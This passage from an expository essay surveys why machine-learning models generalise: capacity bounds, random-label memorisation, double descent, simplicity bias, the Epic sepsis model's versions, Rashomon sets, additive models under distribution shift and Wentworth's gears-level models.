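| − | + | 11π | 1.1π | 0.11π |
| + | − | 101π | 10.1π | 1.01π |
| − | − | 111π | 11.1π | 1.11π |

The sine is positive between 0 and π, negative between π and 2π, and repeats every 2π. So 10.1π has the same sine as 0.1π and gives a plus, while 11.1π has the same sine as 1.1π and gives a minus.

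The same recipe works for any number of points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. It starts with α = π and adds 10^i × π for each point 10^(−i) that should get a minus. Each such term adds exactly π at that point, which flips its label. At larger points it adds an even multiple of π, which leaves their labels unchanged. At smaller points it adds at most a tenth of π, and these small additions together never reach π. The class can therefore label arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite, although its rules have fewer parameters than a straight line in the plane.

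The digits of the parameter only store the data, as in Boué's formula, so a perfect fit gives no information about the next point. All four values of α in the table predict a plus at 0.001, whatever the first two labels were.

### Networks that fit random labels

Large neural networks raise the opposite difficulty, because they generalise even though their classes are far too rich for the guarantees to apply. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a network with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. They first used the correct labels, then trained the same kind of network in the same way on random labels.

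| Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

With random labels there is nothing to learn, so the network did no better on held-out images than guessing among ten categories. But it still memorised every training label. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels. Networks could even fit images of random noise.

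The gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 percentage points with correct labels and 90 with random ones. A bound that depends only on the model class, the training procedure and the number of cases has the same value in both experiments. Since that value must be at least 90 points, the bound can't explain why the gap was only 14 with correct labels. Training may reach only a small part of the class, but that part also has high capacity, because the same training fit random labels perfectly.

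Regularisation doesn't explain the result either. The figures in the table come from training without data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped copies of the images, and without weight decay, which penalises large weights. Using both raised accuracy on held-out images to 89.05%, but the network reached most of that accuracy without them. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with two layers and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n cases with d measurements each. For 10,000 patients with 50 measurements each, that is 20,050 parameters, far fewer than the hundred thousand in the hospital's network.

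A model interpolates its training data when it fits all of them exactly. Statisticians used to expect models that interpolate noisy data to predict poorly. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, call it "benign overfitting" when such a model predicts well. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation", because "overfitting" already suggests failure.

They also explain why no sharper version of the usual guarantee could cover such cases. Suppose chance plays enough of a role in pneumonia that even the best possible rule errs on 10% of new patients. An interpolating model has no training errors and a true risk of at least 10%, so the gap between its training error and true risk is at least ten percentage points, however many records the hospital collects. Its predictions may still be nearly as good as possible. In the linear models that Bartlett and his co-authors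 analyse, the fitted function is the sum of a simple part, which is useful for prediction, and a spiky part, which makes the function pass through the noisy cases but has little effect on predictions for new cases because they seldom land on a spike.

### Double descent

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and three colleagues described a pattern that seemed to overturn the textbook account of complexity. As they added parameters to a model, test error first fell and then rose, as the textbooks predict, peaking around the point where the model could just fit all the training data. It then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They found this "double descent" in neural networks, decision trees and linear regression.

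Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, repeated the experiments that did not involve deep networks and found that the horizontal axis combined two quantities. A single decision tree can't have more leaves (final regions) than training cases, so to add parameters beyond that limit, the 2019 experiment averaged over more and more full-sized trees. When Curth and colleagues varied only the size of the trees, error followed the usual U-shape or levelled off, and when they varied only the number of trees, it fell and then levelled off. The peak appeared where the experiment switched from growing larger trees to adding more of them, and switching earlier could move the peak or remove it.

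For linear regression the switch is harder to see. Once there are more parameters than cases, infinitely many solutions fit the data perfectly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest weights. Curth and colleagues prove that this is the same as fitting only n weights to n combinations of the inputs, where n is the number of cases and the combinations are computed without using the outcomes. Further parameters improve the combinations but add no fitted weights. When they plotted error against an effective number of parameters, the double descent curve became U-shaped.

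The sine class had already shown that parameter count is a poor measure of flexibility, and this work shows the same for ordinary methods. It doesn't cover deep networks, and it doesn't undermine the random-label experiment, because that experiment doesn't rely on counting parameters.

### A bias towards simple functions

If many models fit the data perfectly, something must determine which one training returns. The most popular explanation of benign interpolation is that networks have an inductive bias towards simple functions. In *Fit without fear*, Belkin (2021) proposes that learning works by choosing the smoothest function that fits the data, though he calls his overall view "to a degree, conjectural". His proposal would also explain the second descent in test error, because a larger class of functions contains every function in the smaller one, so its smoothest perfect fit is at least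 as smooth.

For linear models, it can be proved that training favours simple solutions, if simplicity is measured by the size of the weights instead of by smoothness. Suppose a model predicts days in hospital from the widths in centimetres of two shadows, one on each lung. Its only training record is of a patient who had a 1 cm shadow on each lung and stayed for two days. Weights of 2 and 0 fit this record, and so do 5 and −3. But if training starts with both weights at zero and adjusts them step by step, it ends at 1 and 1, which has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit.

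Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this is not special to networks. He recommends a large class of functions with a "soft" bias, which prefers some without excluding any. His example is a polynomial with terms up to x^15 and a penalty that grows with the power, so that the curve uses high powers only when the data require them. On three test problems, across a range of sample sizes, it did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of the same order. A polynomial of order 150 with a similar penalty can fit pure noise exactly and still give a sensible curve for structured data, so it reproduces benign interpolation without a network.

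The best experimental evidence comes from *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), because they varied the bias itself. Their experiment is a larger version of the hospital with three findings. Seven yes-or-no inputs give 128 possible cases, and the network trains on 64 of them and is tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training cases perfectly. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. They then changed the spread of the random starting weights, since a wider spread weakens the network's bias towards compressible functions.

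When the target function was simple, networks with the strong bias made far fewer errors on the unseen cases than networks with the weaker bias. When the target was very complex, both did badly. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems.

Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional unit of complexity, so complex functions were still more probable in total. The stronger bias roughly cancelled this growth. Another experiment excluded all functions above a chosen level of complexity. Raising that limit beyond the complexity of the target made the random learner steadily worse but hardly affected the strongly biased network. A strong enough preference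 for simple functions can therefore have much the same effect as excluding complex ones.

Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. Zhang and colleagues point to the training procedure, as in the linear example. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of their paper, reports that drawing weights at random until the network fits the data yields much the same functions as training does. Wilson cites similar results for other networks. If this holds in general, most of the bias comes from how weights correspond to functions, and training only has to find a fit.

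### Simple classes and simple models

In August 2026 Sterkenburg and colleagues replied to these explanations. They find the same three steps in each: the learning method has an implicit bias, the bias favours simple functions, and favouring simple functions is good for generalisation. They accept that the first step is well supported in some settings. They object to the third step because they think it relies on the word "simplicity" instead of a proof.

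In the classical theory, simplicity means the low capacity of a model class, and a theorem connects it to a small generalisation gap. In the new explanations, simplicity is a property of individual models, such as smoothness, small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects any of these properties to generalisation in a comparable way. The preference for simplicity is an assumption about which functions are likely to be right, though calling it "Occam's razor" makes it look like a familiar principle of method.

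Such a theorem would be hard to find, they argue, because the simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it. In the lung example, if the hospital records only the left shadow in millimetres, the same patient has a 10 on the left and a 1 on the right, and the smallest weights that fit are now about 0.198 and 0.0198. For a new patient with only a 1 cm shadow on the right, this model predicts a stay of about half an hour, while the model in centimetres predicts one day, even though both use the smallest weights that fit. "Smaller weights are better" is therefore incomplete without the units, and the choice of units is part of the inductive bias. Capacity doesn't have this problem, because both ways of recording the shadow give the same class of functions.

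Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that part of the classical guarantee holds even when a method's inductive bias doesn't suit the problem. This is their reply to the objection that the new explanations are no worse than the old one, since every learning method needs a suitable bias. If a hospital chooses a low-capacity class that turns out to be bad, the gap will probably still be small, and the hospital will be able to detect the problem from the high training error. An interpolating network has zero training error whether or not its preference for simple functions suits the problem, so the hospital couldn't detect a mismatch from the training data.

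This reply identifies a real gap in the simplicity explanations, but it doesn't show that they are false. In the experiments with seven inputs, a stronger bias towards compressible functions improved predictions when the target was compressible. It remains unexplained why the targets that people care about should be compressible.

### Whether compression bounds fill the gap

Wilson believes that a suitable theorem has existed for decades. Before seeing the data, give each model h a weight P(h), so that the weights of all the models add up to no more than one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model then satisfies

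true risk ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

where n is the number of training cases. If 1,000 models share the weight equally, the result is essentially the bound for a finite class. But the weights may also be unequal. If a model's weight halves with every additional binary digit in its compressed file, models that compress well get the tighter bounds.

These bounds can be informative for large networks. Wilson cites one that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability. The bounds also distinguish between correct and random labels, which capacity cannot do. A model that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten categories must contain about 166,000 bits, which makes the added term greater than 1. For the term to stay below ten percentage points with 50,000 images, the compressed model would have to fit into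 about 180 bytes.

Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such a bound is tight only if the models that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen weights, and the theorem gives no reason to expect this. The paper that derives the 16.6% bound appeals to the large amount of structure in real datasets, which is the kind of assumption in dispute. Bounds based on the size of a network's weights are no more helpful. They use the weights to pick out a class of networks and prove something about that class, but for interpolating networks they are usually too loose to be informative.

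Both sides are partly right. If a model fits well and a small file reproduces it, the guarantee needs only the one-source assumption and a compression method chosen beforehand. It doesn't need the world to be simple. But it doesn't explain why training found such a model, and it doesn't favour simplicity as such. A hospital could give half of all the weight to one huge lookup table, provided that it named the table before seeing the records. With 10,000 patients, the added term for that table would be only 1.4 percentage points. The bound is tighter for models given large weights in advance, and only a few models can have them because the weights can't add up to more than one. Favouring short descriptions is one way to choose those few.

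### Three ways to justify the bias

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three arguments for preferring simple functions and endorse none. The boldest is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, and that this is a basic principle of inductive reasoning that cannot be derived from a deeper one. Sterkenburg and his co-authors find such a general metaphysical claim hard to believe. They add that the success of networks can't be used as evidence for it, because the claim is supposed to explain that success.

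Perhaps people make the data simple instead. Researchers decide what to record, sort it into categories and put it into a standard format. In CIFAR-10, for example, every photograph is 32 by 32 pixels and has one of ten labels. This preparation may leave simple patterns for a network to find, even if nobody planned them. The explanation is less plausible for internet text, which developers use with very little preparation.

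A more modest approach is to defend the bias one field at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs of the real world have particular statistical regularities, including power-law correlations, and that deep networks are good at finding them. Damien Teney and colleagues reported in 2025 that a common type of network has a bias close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to other tasks, such as learning from tables of measurements, which make up most of a hospital's records.

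Sterkenburg and colleagues call this approach a retreat, since it gives up on a general principle. But it is the most promising of the three, because researchers can test it by changing the bias, as Mingard and his co-authors did, and seeing in which fields the predictions get worse. It also fits Norton's material theory of induction.

A simplicity bias that works in-distribution may still do harm out-of-distribution. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on a shortcut, a superficial feature that predicts the right answer in the training data and in held-out data from the same source, but not elsewhere. The paper uses a low-capacity network to detect shortcuts. If the network can solve a task that ought to be difficult, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

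The kind of simplicity in these explanations also doesn't make a model easier to read. Wilson reports that trained networks with more parameters often compress into smaller files than those with fewer, and he thinks this is one reason larger networks generalise better. If he is right, the simplest model by this measure may have the most weights to read.

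## Interpretable models that fail and opaque models that hold up

Results about simplicity cannot settle whether readable models predict better, because a model can be simple by some measures and still be hard to read. Individual examples are enough to show that generalisation and interpretability are different concepts. It is harder to establish whether the two vary independently among the models people build. That requires a theory of when readability reduces accuracy, as well as direct comparisons.

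### The spacing of the planets

In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Daniel Titius published a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun, and Johann Elert Bode made it widely known a few years later. If the Earth's distance is 1, the rule is

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. Mercury needs an exception, since its distance is the 0.4 alone. Astronomers knew of nothing at n = 3.

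| Body | Discovered | Distance from the rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | before the rule | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | before the rule | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | before the rule | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | before the rule | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Jupiter | before the rule | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | before the rule | 10.0 | 9.58 |
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Ceres | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

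Uranus was found within about 2% of the predicted distance, and Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, was found within about 1% of the distance predicted for the gap at n = 3. For Neptune, the rule gives a distance 29% too large.

The rule meets the strictest standard of interpretability, because anyone can work through it in a few seconds. It also fit two bodies discovered after Titius wrote it down. Neptune was farther out than any planet used to fit the rule, but so was Uranus, so distance alone was no reason to trust the prediction for Uranus and doubt the one for Neptune. Asking whether Neptune was in-distribution makes little sense, since the planets of one solar system are not independent draws from a common source. People who read the rule knew exactly what it predicted for the next planet, but they had no reason to think the distances should keep roughly doubling, and the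 formula doesn't contain one.

### A simple model for sepsis

A model used in hospitals is a more serious example than the planetary rule, which was tested on only three new cases. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, released a model to warn doctors of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe this first version as a penalised logistic regression, a linear model that converts its weighted sum into a probability and is fitted with a penalty on large weights. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, add that the weights were fixed,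 so the model did not adapt to individual hospitals.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. They measured an AUC of 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

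Epic's own tests at three sites gave results from 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The same review pooled three outside studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found 0.65. Individual results ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

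Part of the gap between Epic's figures and the later ones comes from different definitions of sepsis rather than from new patients. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, and the outside researchers did not. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of these researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls its definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model may have predicted billing codes fairly well but sepsis itself badly. Definitions don't explain everything, though. When Wong, Currey and colleagues applied a single definition in four health systems, the AUC of the model's first version still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

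The model had a simple form, but Epic treated its details as proprietary. In ContagionLive's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021), the investigator behind the Michigan study calls for a better understanding of how such tools work internally. Secrecy and complexity are different obstacles to understanding a model. If Epic had published the weights, more people could have read the model, but its predictions and AUC would have been the same.

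Wong, Currey and colleagues suspect that using antibiotics as an input was one of the model's weaknesses. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a warning that depends on the order comes late. If the list of inputs had been published, any doctor who read it could have raised this objection without testing the model. The model is still a weaker example than the planetary rule because, as Lipton pointed out, a logistic regression with enough inputs is also hard to follow.

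### An opaque successor

In 2022 Epic released a second version, built from gradient-boosted trees. Training fits small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and the model adds up their outputs. A person can read any one tree but can't follow the sum of many. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

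Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. All the visits took place after the hospitals had installed the new version, so none could have been in its training data.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | penalised logistic regression | gradient-boosted trees |
| AUC in the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
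| Share of flagged visits with sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The opaque version did better in every system and on every measure. It still produced many false alarms. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis beginning within 12 hours.

The comparison doesn't show that opacity helped. Each hospital had adjusted version 2 to its own earlier patients, so its test was close to in-distribution, whereas version 1 kept its fixed weights. Epic had also changed the design in response to earlier criticism. Doctors saw the alerts from version 2 but not those from version 1. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders, so some alerts could have caused patients to be counted as having sepsis. The researchers found no significant change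 in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem with alerts by hiding the scores from doctors. They trained version 2 on about 250,000 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals between January and May 2023, and tested it on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024. Under the other study's definition of sepsis, the AUC was 0.89 and did not decline from week to week. When they counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.75. The model still performed well on patients admitted months after its training data ended, but it was much worse at detecting sepsis before doctors suspected it.

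CASP, a contest held every two years, similarly uses blind tests to assess protein-structure prediction. Teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2, a deep network, predicted many of them about as accurately as laboratory methods do. The contest did not require teams to explain their predictions, and nobody could follow how AlphaFold 2's weights produced a given structure.

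### What a restriction to readable models costs

These cases show that either property can occur without the other, but a few examples can't establish a general tendency. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. The size of the trade-off is the accuracy that people lose by choosing an interpretable model anyway. This account is more exact than the assumption, made by many authors, that readability always reduces accuracy.

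Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, worked out when people have to pay this price. They did not try to define interpretability. Instead, they supposed that someone has gone through a class H and marked some of its models as interpretable, without looking at the training data. The learning method then returns the model with the fewest training errors, either from the whole of H or only from the marked part. The true risk of this model is a sum:

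true risk = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the true risk of the best model in the class. Estimation error is how much higher the returned model's true risk is. The method may miss the best model because others fit the training cases by luck. Restricting H to interpretable models can't lower the approximation error, because it adds no new models. But it often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer models that could fit by luck. The restriction improves predictions if the estimation error falls by more than the approximation error rises.

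Suppose the best model in H is wrong about 6% of new patients and the best readable one is wrong about 8%. These figures and those below are invented.

| Class | Best model in the class | Returned after 500 patients | Returned after 500,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of H | 6% | 12% | 6.1% |
| Readable models only | 8% | 9% | 8.0% |

The restriction lowers the true risk by three percentage points with 500 patients but raises it by nearly two with 500,000. The estimation error is never more than twice the largest generalisation gap in the class, and if the VC dimension is finite, this gap shrinks towards zero as the number of patients grows. With enough data, only the approximation error matters, so a restriction to readable models either lowers accuracy or makes no difference. When data is scarce, the restriction can act as regularisation.

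Little data doesn't always favour the smaller class. If H contains an almost perfect model, the bound on the class's estimation error can shrink in proportion to C/m instead of √(C/m), where C is the capacity of the class and m is the number of training cases. Ignoring constants, such a class with a capacity of 100 has a bound of 0.01 after 10,000 cases. A readable class with a capacity of 25 that lacks a near-perfect model has a bound of 0.05 after the same number of cases.

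A restriction can also make a good model harder to find. Suppose a hospital wants a rule of the form "predict death if A and B, or C and D, or E and F", where each letter stands for a finding. A doctor can follow such a rule easily, but when there are many findings and the groups can be any length, no efficient method can reliably find a good rule with three groups unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. We can rewrite any such rule as a list of conditions that must all hold: "A or C or E", "A or C or F", and so on. Three groups of two findings give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions, and three groups of five give 125. There is an efficient method for learning these lists, although its guarantee needs more training cases, but a hospital that insists on the short form can't use it.

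The short rule is far easier to read than the long list, but both give the same prediction for every possible patient. They therefore have the same true risk, whether the patients are in-distribution or out-of-distribution, so making a model readable does not in itself make it more accurate.

The analysis has limits that Dziugaite and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They treat interpretability as a yes-or-no property on which everyone agrees, and their guarantees cover only new cases from the same source. The guarantees would no longer apply if doctors decided which models counted as readable after seeing the fitted models. As with the earlier bounds, a class of unreadable models with the same capacity and an equally good best member would have the same guarantee. They reply that if people enforce interpretability by restricting the class of models, whatever follows from the restriction also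 follows from demanding interpretability. This is correct, but it means any gain in their analysis comes from the smaller capacity.

### When an accurate readable model probably exists

The price of interpretability depends on how good the best readable model is, and a hospital usually can't know this before searching for it. The search may be expensive. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, looked for a sign that would show in advance whether it is worthwhile. They started from the set of all models that fit the training data almost as well as the best one:

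Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }

Here F is the model class, L(f) is the average loss of a model on the training data, and θ is a tolerance the user chooses. If the loss is the error rate and the best model errs on 10% of the cases, then with θ at one percentage point the set contains every model that errs on at most 11%. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film Rashomon, in which four people give different accounts of the same crimes.

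Their main idea is that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. Suppose that 500 simple models are scattered at random through the class, and that 1% of all models are in the Rashomon set, meaning their true risk is close to the best. The chance that all 500 fall outside the set is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If only one model in 10,000 is in the set, that chance rises to about 95%.

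Semenova and her co-authors acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample and might all lie in a part of the class where every model is bad. They therefore prove a second result that replaces the random scatter with three conditions. The loss must be smooth, so that two models with nearly the same outputs have nearly the same loss. Every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model within a small distance of it. The set must also be wide enough to hold balls of models, where a ball contains every model within that distance of its centre. Under these conditions, the set contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls that fit inside it. Each of these simple models also has the tighter guarantee of the simple class.

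Much of the conclusion follows from the condition that every accurate model has a simple model close to it. If the loss is also smooth, some simple model is nearly as good as the best, even if the Rashomon set is small. If the set is large, there are several such models, and they stay within the chosen tolerance. The smoothness condition rules out using a plain count of errors as the loss, because moving a predicted probability from 0.49 to 0.51 can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Semenova and colleagues concede that most of the conditions are hard to check for the methods and datasets used in practice.

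"Simple" in these theorems means that a model belongs to a class with low capacity or few members, which doesn't guarantee that anyone can read it. But in the paper's example, the simpler models are also readable. They are scoring systems with a few whole-number weights, much like CRB-65, while the larger class contains linear models with arbitrary weights.

Comparing several standard methods is an easier way to judge whether the Rashomon set is large. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends this rule of thumb: if boosted trees, neural networks, random forests and logistic regression all perform about equally well, the set is probably large, and a simpler model may do just as well. The rule is based on an observed correlation, not a proof, but it is still sensible advice. If logistic regression performs about as well as the others, the hospital may already have its readable model.

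On this view, the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy depends on the problem. It may be absent where many kinds of model perform equally well, and steep where only one kind performs well. But a model's membership of the Rashomon set depends on its performance on data from the training source. Models that score equally there can still behave differently on other data, which is called underspecification. A readable model that matches its rivals in-distribution may therefore do better or worse than them after a shift.

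### Additive models on unfamiliar cases

The most direct recent comparison under distribution shift uses GA2Ms, which are generalised additive models with pairwise terms. They add a surface for each pair of inputs to the usual curve for each single input. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built a version from splines, which are curves that pass through adjustable points.

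They first tested the additive model in-distribution on 300 tabular datasets. Without the tuning that the other methods had received, it ranked 11th of 29 methods at regression and 7th of 32 at both binary and multiclass classification. An additive model can therefore compete with opaque ones on this kind of data, although several opaque models did better.

For the test under shift, the researchers used datasets with numerical inputs and a numerical target. They cut a connected region out of the middle of each dataset, trained on the cases outside it and tested on those inside. They used a search procedure to position the region so that it would be hard for a simple learning method to predict. The relation between inputs and outcomes stayed the same, and only the combinations of inputs were new. In a hospital, this would be like training on patients with a range of ages and blood pressures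 but leaving out everyone around 50 with moderately low pressure.

The comparison model was built with LightGBM, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees. The researchers measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average, and can fall far below 0 for worse models. They compared how much each model's R² dropped between the ordinary test and the test on the missing region.

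On 18 of 22 datasets, the additive model's R² fell by less than LightGBM's. The average difference was 0.247, with a 95% interval from 0.048 to 0.488. But two datasets account for 62% of the total advantage, and without them the average is about 0.10. On one of these, a dataset of laptop prices, both models failed, with an R² of −0.01 for the additive model and −2.36 for LightGBM. On the other, called "treasury", the additive model kept an R² of 0.90 while LightGBM's fell to −0.28.

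The choice of datasets also matters. Dimitriadis and colleagues cut regions out of 40 datasets, then excluded those on which both models scored below zero out-of-distribution, reasoning that neither had learned anything useful. Their supplement gives the scores for 12 of the excluded datasets, and LightGBM's R² fell by less on eight of them. On two related datasets about computer activity, the additive model's R² dropped from 0.98 in-distribution to −111 and −232, while LightGBM's dropped to between −5 and −6. Adding only these two would turn the additive model's average advantage of 0.247 into a disadvantage of about 13.6.

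Two datasets can shift the average so much that it is a poor summary. The count of 18 out of 22 is more informative, and it suggests that the additive model usually handles a gap in the data better when at least one of the models can handle it at all. But its failures can be catastrophic, and a hospital would care more about those than about the average. The study also leaves out categorical inputs and shifts in which a misleading association in the training data disappears or reverses.

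### Training networks on their explanations

Some researchers leave the network opaque and try to improve its explanations during training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, do this for image classifiers. Their explanations are saliency maps. The training procedure minimises a sum of four terms:

total loss = classification + λ₁ × stability + λ₂ × alignment + λ₃ × mixing

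The first term penalises wrong labels. For the stability term, the procedure searches for the tiny change to the image that does the most damage and penalises the resulting change in the prediction or the saliency map. The alignment term penalises differences between the saliency map and a mask that marks the regions that ought to matter, such as the animal and not the grass behind it. The last term uses blends of training images to make the network behave more regularly between them. The λs set the relative weights of the terms.

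The researchers tested the method on eight datasets with changes of source or misleading associations. They report that it beat competing methods on ordinary images and on images altered to fool the network, with a 37% gain on the altered images, and that training took 16% longer. They also offer a theoretical analysis in which stable explanations contribute to stable predictions.

These results don't show that interpretability improved the predictions. The network has as many weights as before, and they are no easier to follow. The change is in a post hoc explanation, and Chen and his co-authors warn that a saliency map can be perfectly stable while pointing to a misleading region. Training on deliberately damaged images is also a well-known way to make networks more robust, with or without saliency maps. The researchers removed each term in turn and summarise the result by saying that every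 removal reduced either robustness or the quality of the explanations, but that would be true even if the alignment term improved only the explanations.

If people draw the masks, the network receives information that the labels do not contain, namely which parts of the picture are relevant. It might benefit just as much from getting this information in another way, for instance by training on copies of the images with different backgrounds. A fair test would give the same masks to both networks and use saliency maps in only one.

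### What produces the gains

The hospital's rule made the same predictions in both versions, though one was easier to read, so readability can change without affecting predictions. If readable models predict better in some setting, the cause must be something that comes with readability or something people do after reading the model. Doctors might find and correct a fault, as they could with the low risk assigned to asthma patients, but nobody corrected the additive models between training and testing.

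Dimitriadis and colleagues credit two features of their model. The first is the smoothness of its splines, which continue gradually across a gap, whereas the output of boosted trees changes in steps. The second is its additive structure. A hospital with no patients around 50 who have moderately low blood pressure still has patients around 50 and patients with moderately low pressure, so the model can fit the curve for each input from data on both sides of the gap and within it. A model that treats every combination of inputs separately has no data to fit there. The advantage is smaller for the pairwise surfaces, and the researchers noticed that some of these had steep slopes where there was no data.

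Their experiment can't separate the two features, because it changed both at once.

| | Smooth output | Output in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, with pairs | the GA2M in the study | a GA2M built from small trees |
| Not additive | a smooth neural network | LightGBM |

The study compared the model in the top left with the one in the bottom right. Researchers could also test the models in the other two cells, since both kinds already exist. If the smooth network did as well as the spline model, smoothness would explain the result rather than readability. If the GA2M built from trees did as well, the additive structure would explain it.

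The additive structure also makes a GA2M readable, because a person can look at one part at a time. This is a reason to expect some correlation between readability and accuracy under this kind of shift, even though neither causes the other. The correlation will be loose, because a model with 50 inputs is as additive as one with five but has 1,225 pairwise surfaces, too many for anyone to keep in mind.

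An additive structure also helps only if the effects in the data roughly add up. One of the 22 datasets, kin8nm, comes from a simulated robot arm, where the effect of turning one joint depends on the positions of many others. On this dataset, the additive model had an R² of 0.61 in-distribution and 0.12 out-of-distribution, compared with 0.82 and 0.47 for LightGBM.

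## Whether a model of the mechanism survives changed conditions

A mechanism model is one whose parts are meant to correspond to parts of the system it predicts. Such models provide the best case for a link between understanding and generalisation, because knowledge of how a system works seems to extend to conditions nobody has observed. For example, someone who knew the length of each segment of the robot arm could calculate where its hand would be for any set of joint angles, including combinations missing from the data. Neither the additive model nor LightGBM supports such a calculation, because both describe only how the recorded outcomes vary with the recorded inputs.

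### Gears inside a box

John Wentworth's LessWrong post *Gears vs Behavior* illustrates the idea with a closed gearbox that has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Competitors receive hundreds of thousands of records of how far the crank and the wheel turned, fit models to 70% of them, and test the models on the rest. The winning entry combines several opaque methods and predicts the wheel's rotation almost perfectly, but nobody can tell from it what is inside the box.

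Two different boxes can behave identically. Suppose one contains a row of three gears with 20, 35 and 40 teeth. Each gear turns the next at a speed set by the ratio of their teeth, so the wheel's speed is the crank's speed multiplied by

20/35 × 35/40 = 1/2

The middle gear's tooth count cancels out of the ratio. A row of five gears with 20, 15, 30, 25 and 40 teeth also gives a ratio of one half. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, and both boxes have an odd number of gears, so the wheel turns the same way as the crank in each. No record of crank and wheel rotations could distinguish the two boxes.

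Wentworth calls a model "gears-level" if it makes falsifiable predictions about the inside of a system, separate from its outward behaviour. Such a model could predict all of the outward behaviour correctly and still be proved wrong by someone who looked inside, so nobody can learn the whole model from outward behaviour alone.

In Wentworth's first example, people have only ever turned the crank by hand, so attaching a motor produces speeds outside the range of the records, but anyone who has seen the gears knows that the ratio is still one half. In his second, someone throws a switch that disconnects the gears. The fitted model keeps predicting that the wheel will turn, while a person who can see what the switch does knows that it will stop. Wentworth accepts that a model without gears can predict very well if data is abundant and conditions stay the same.

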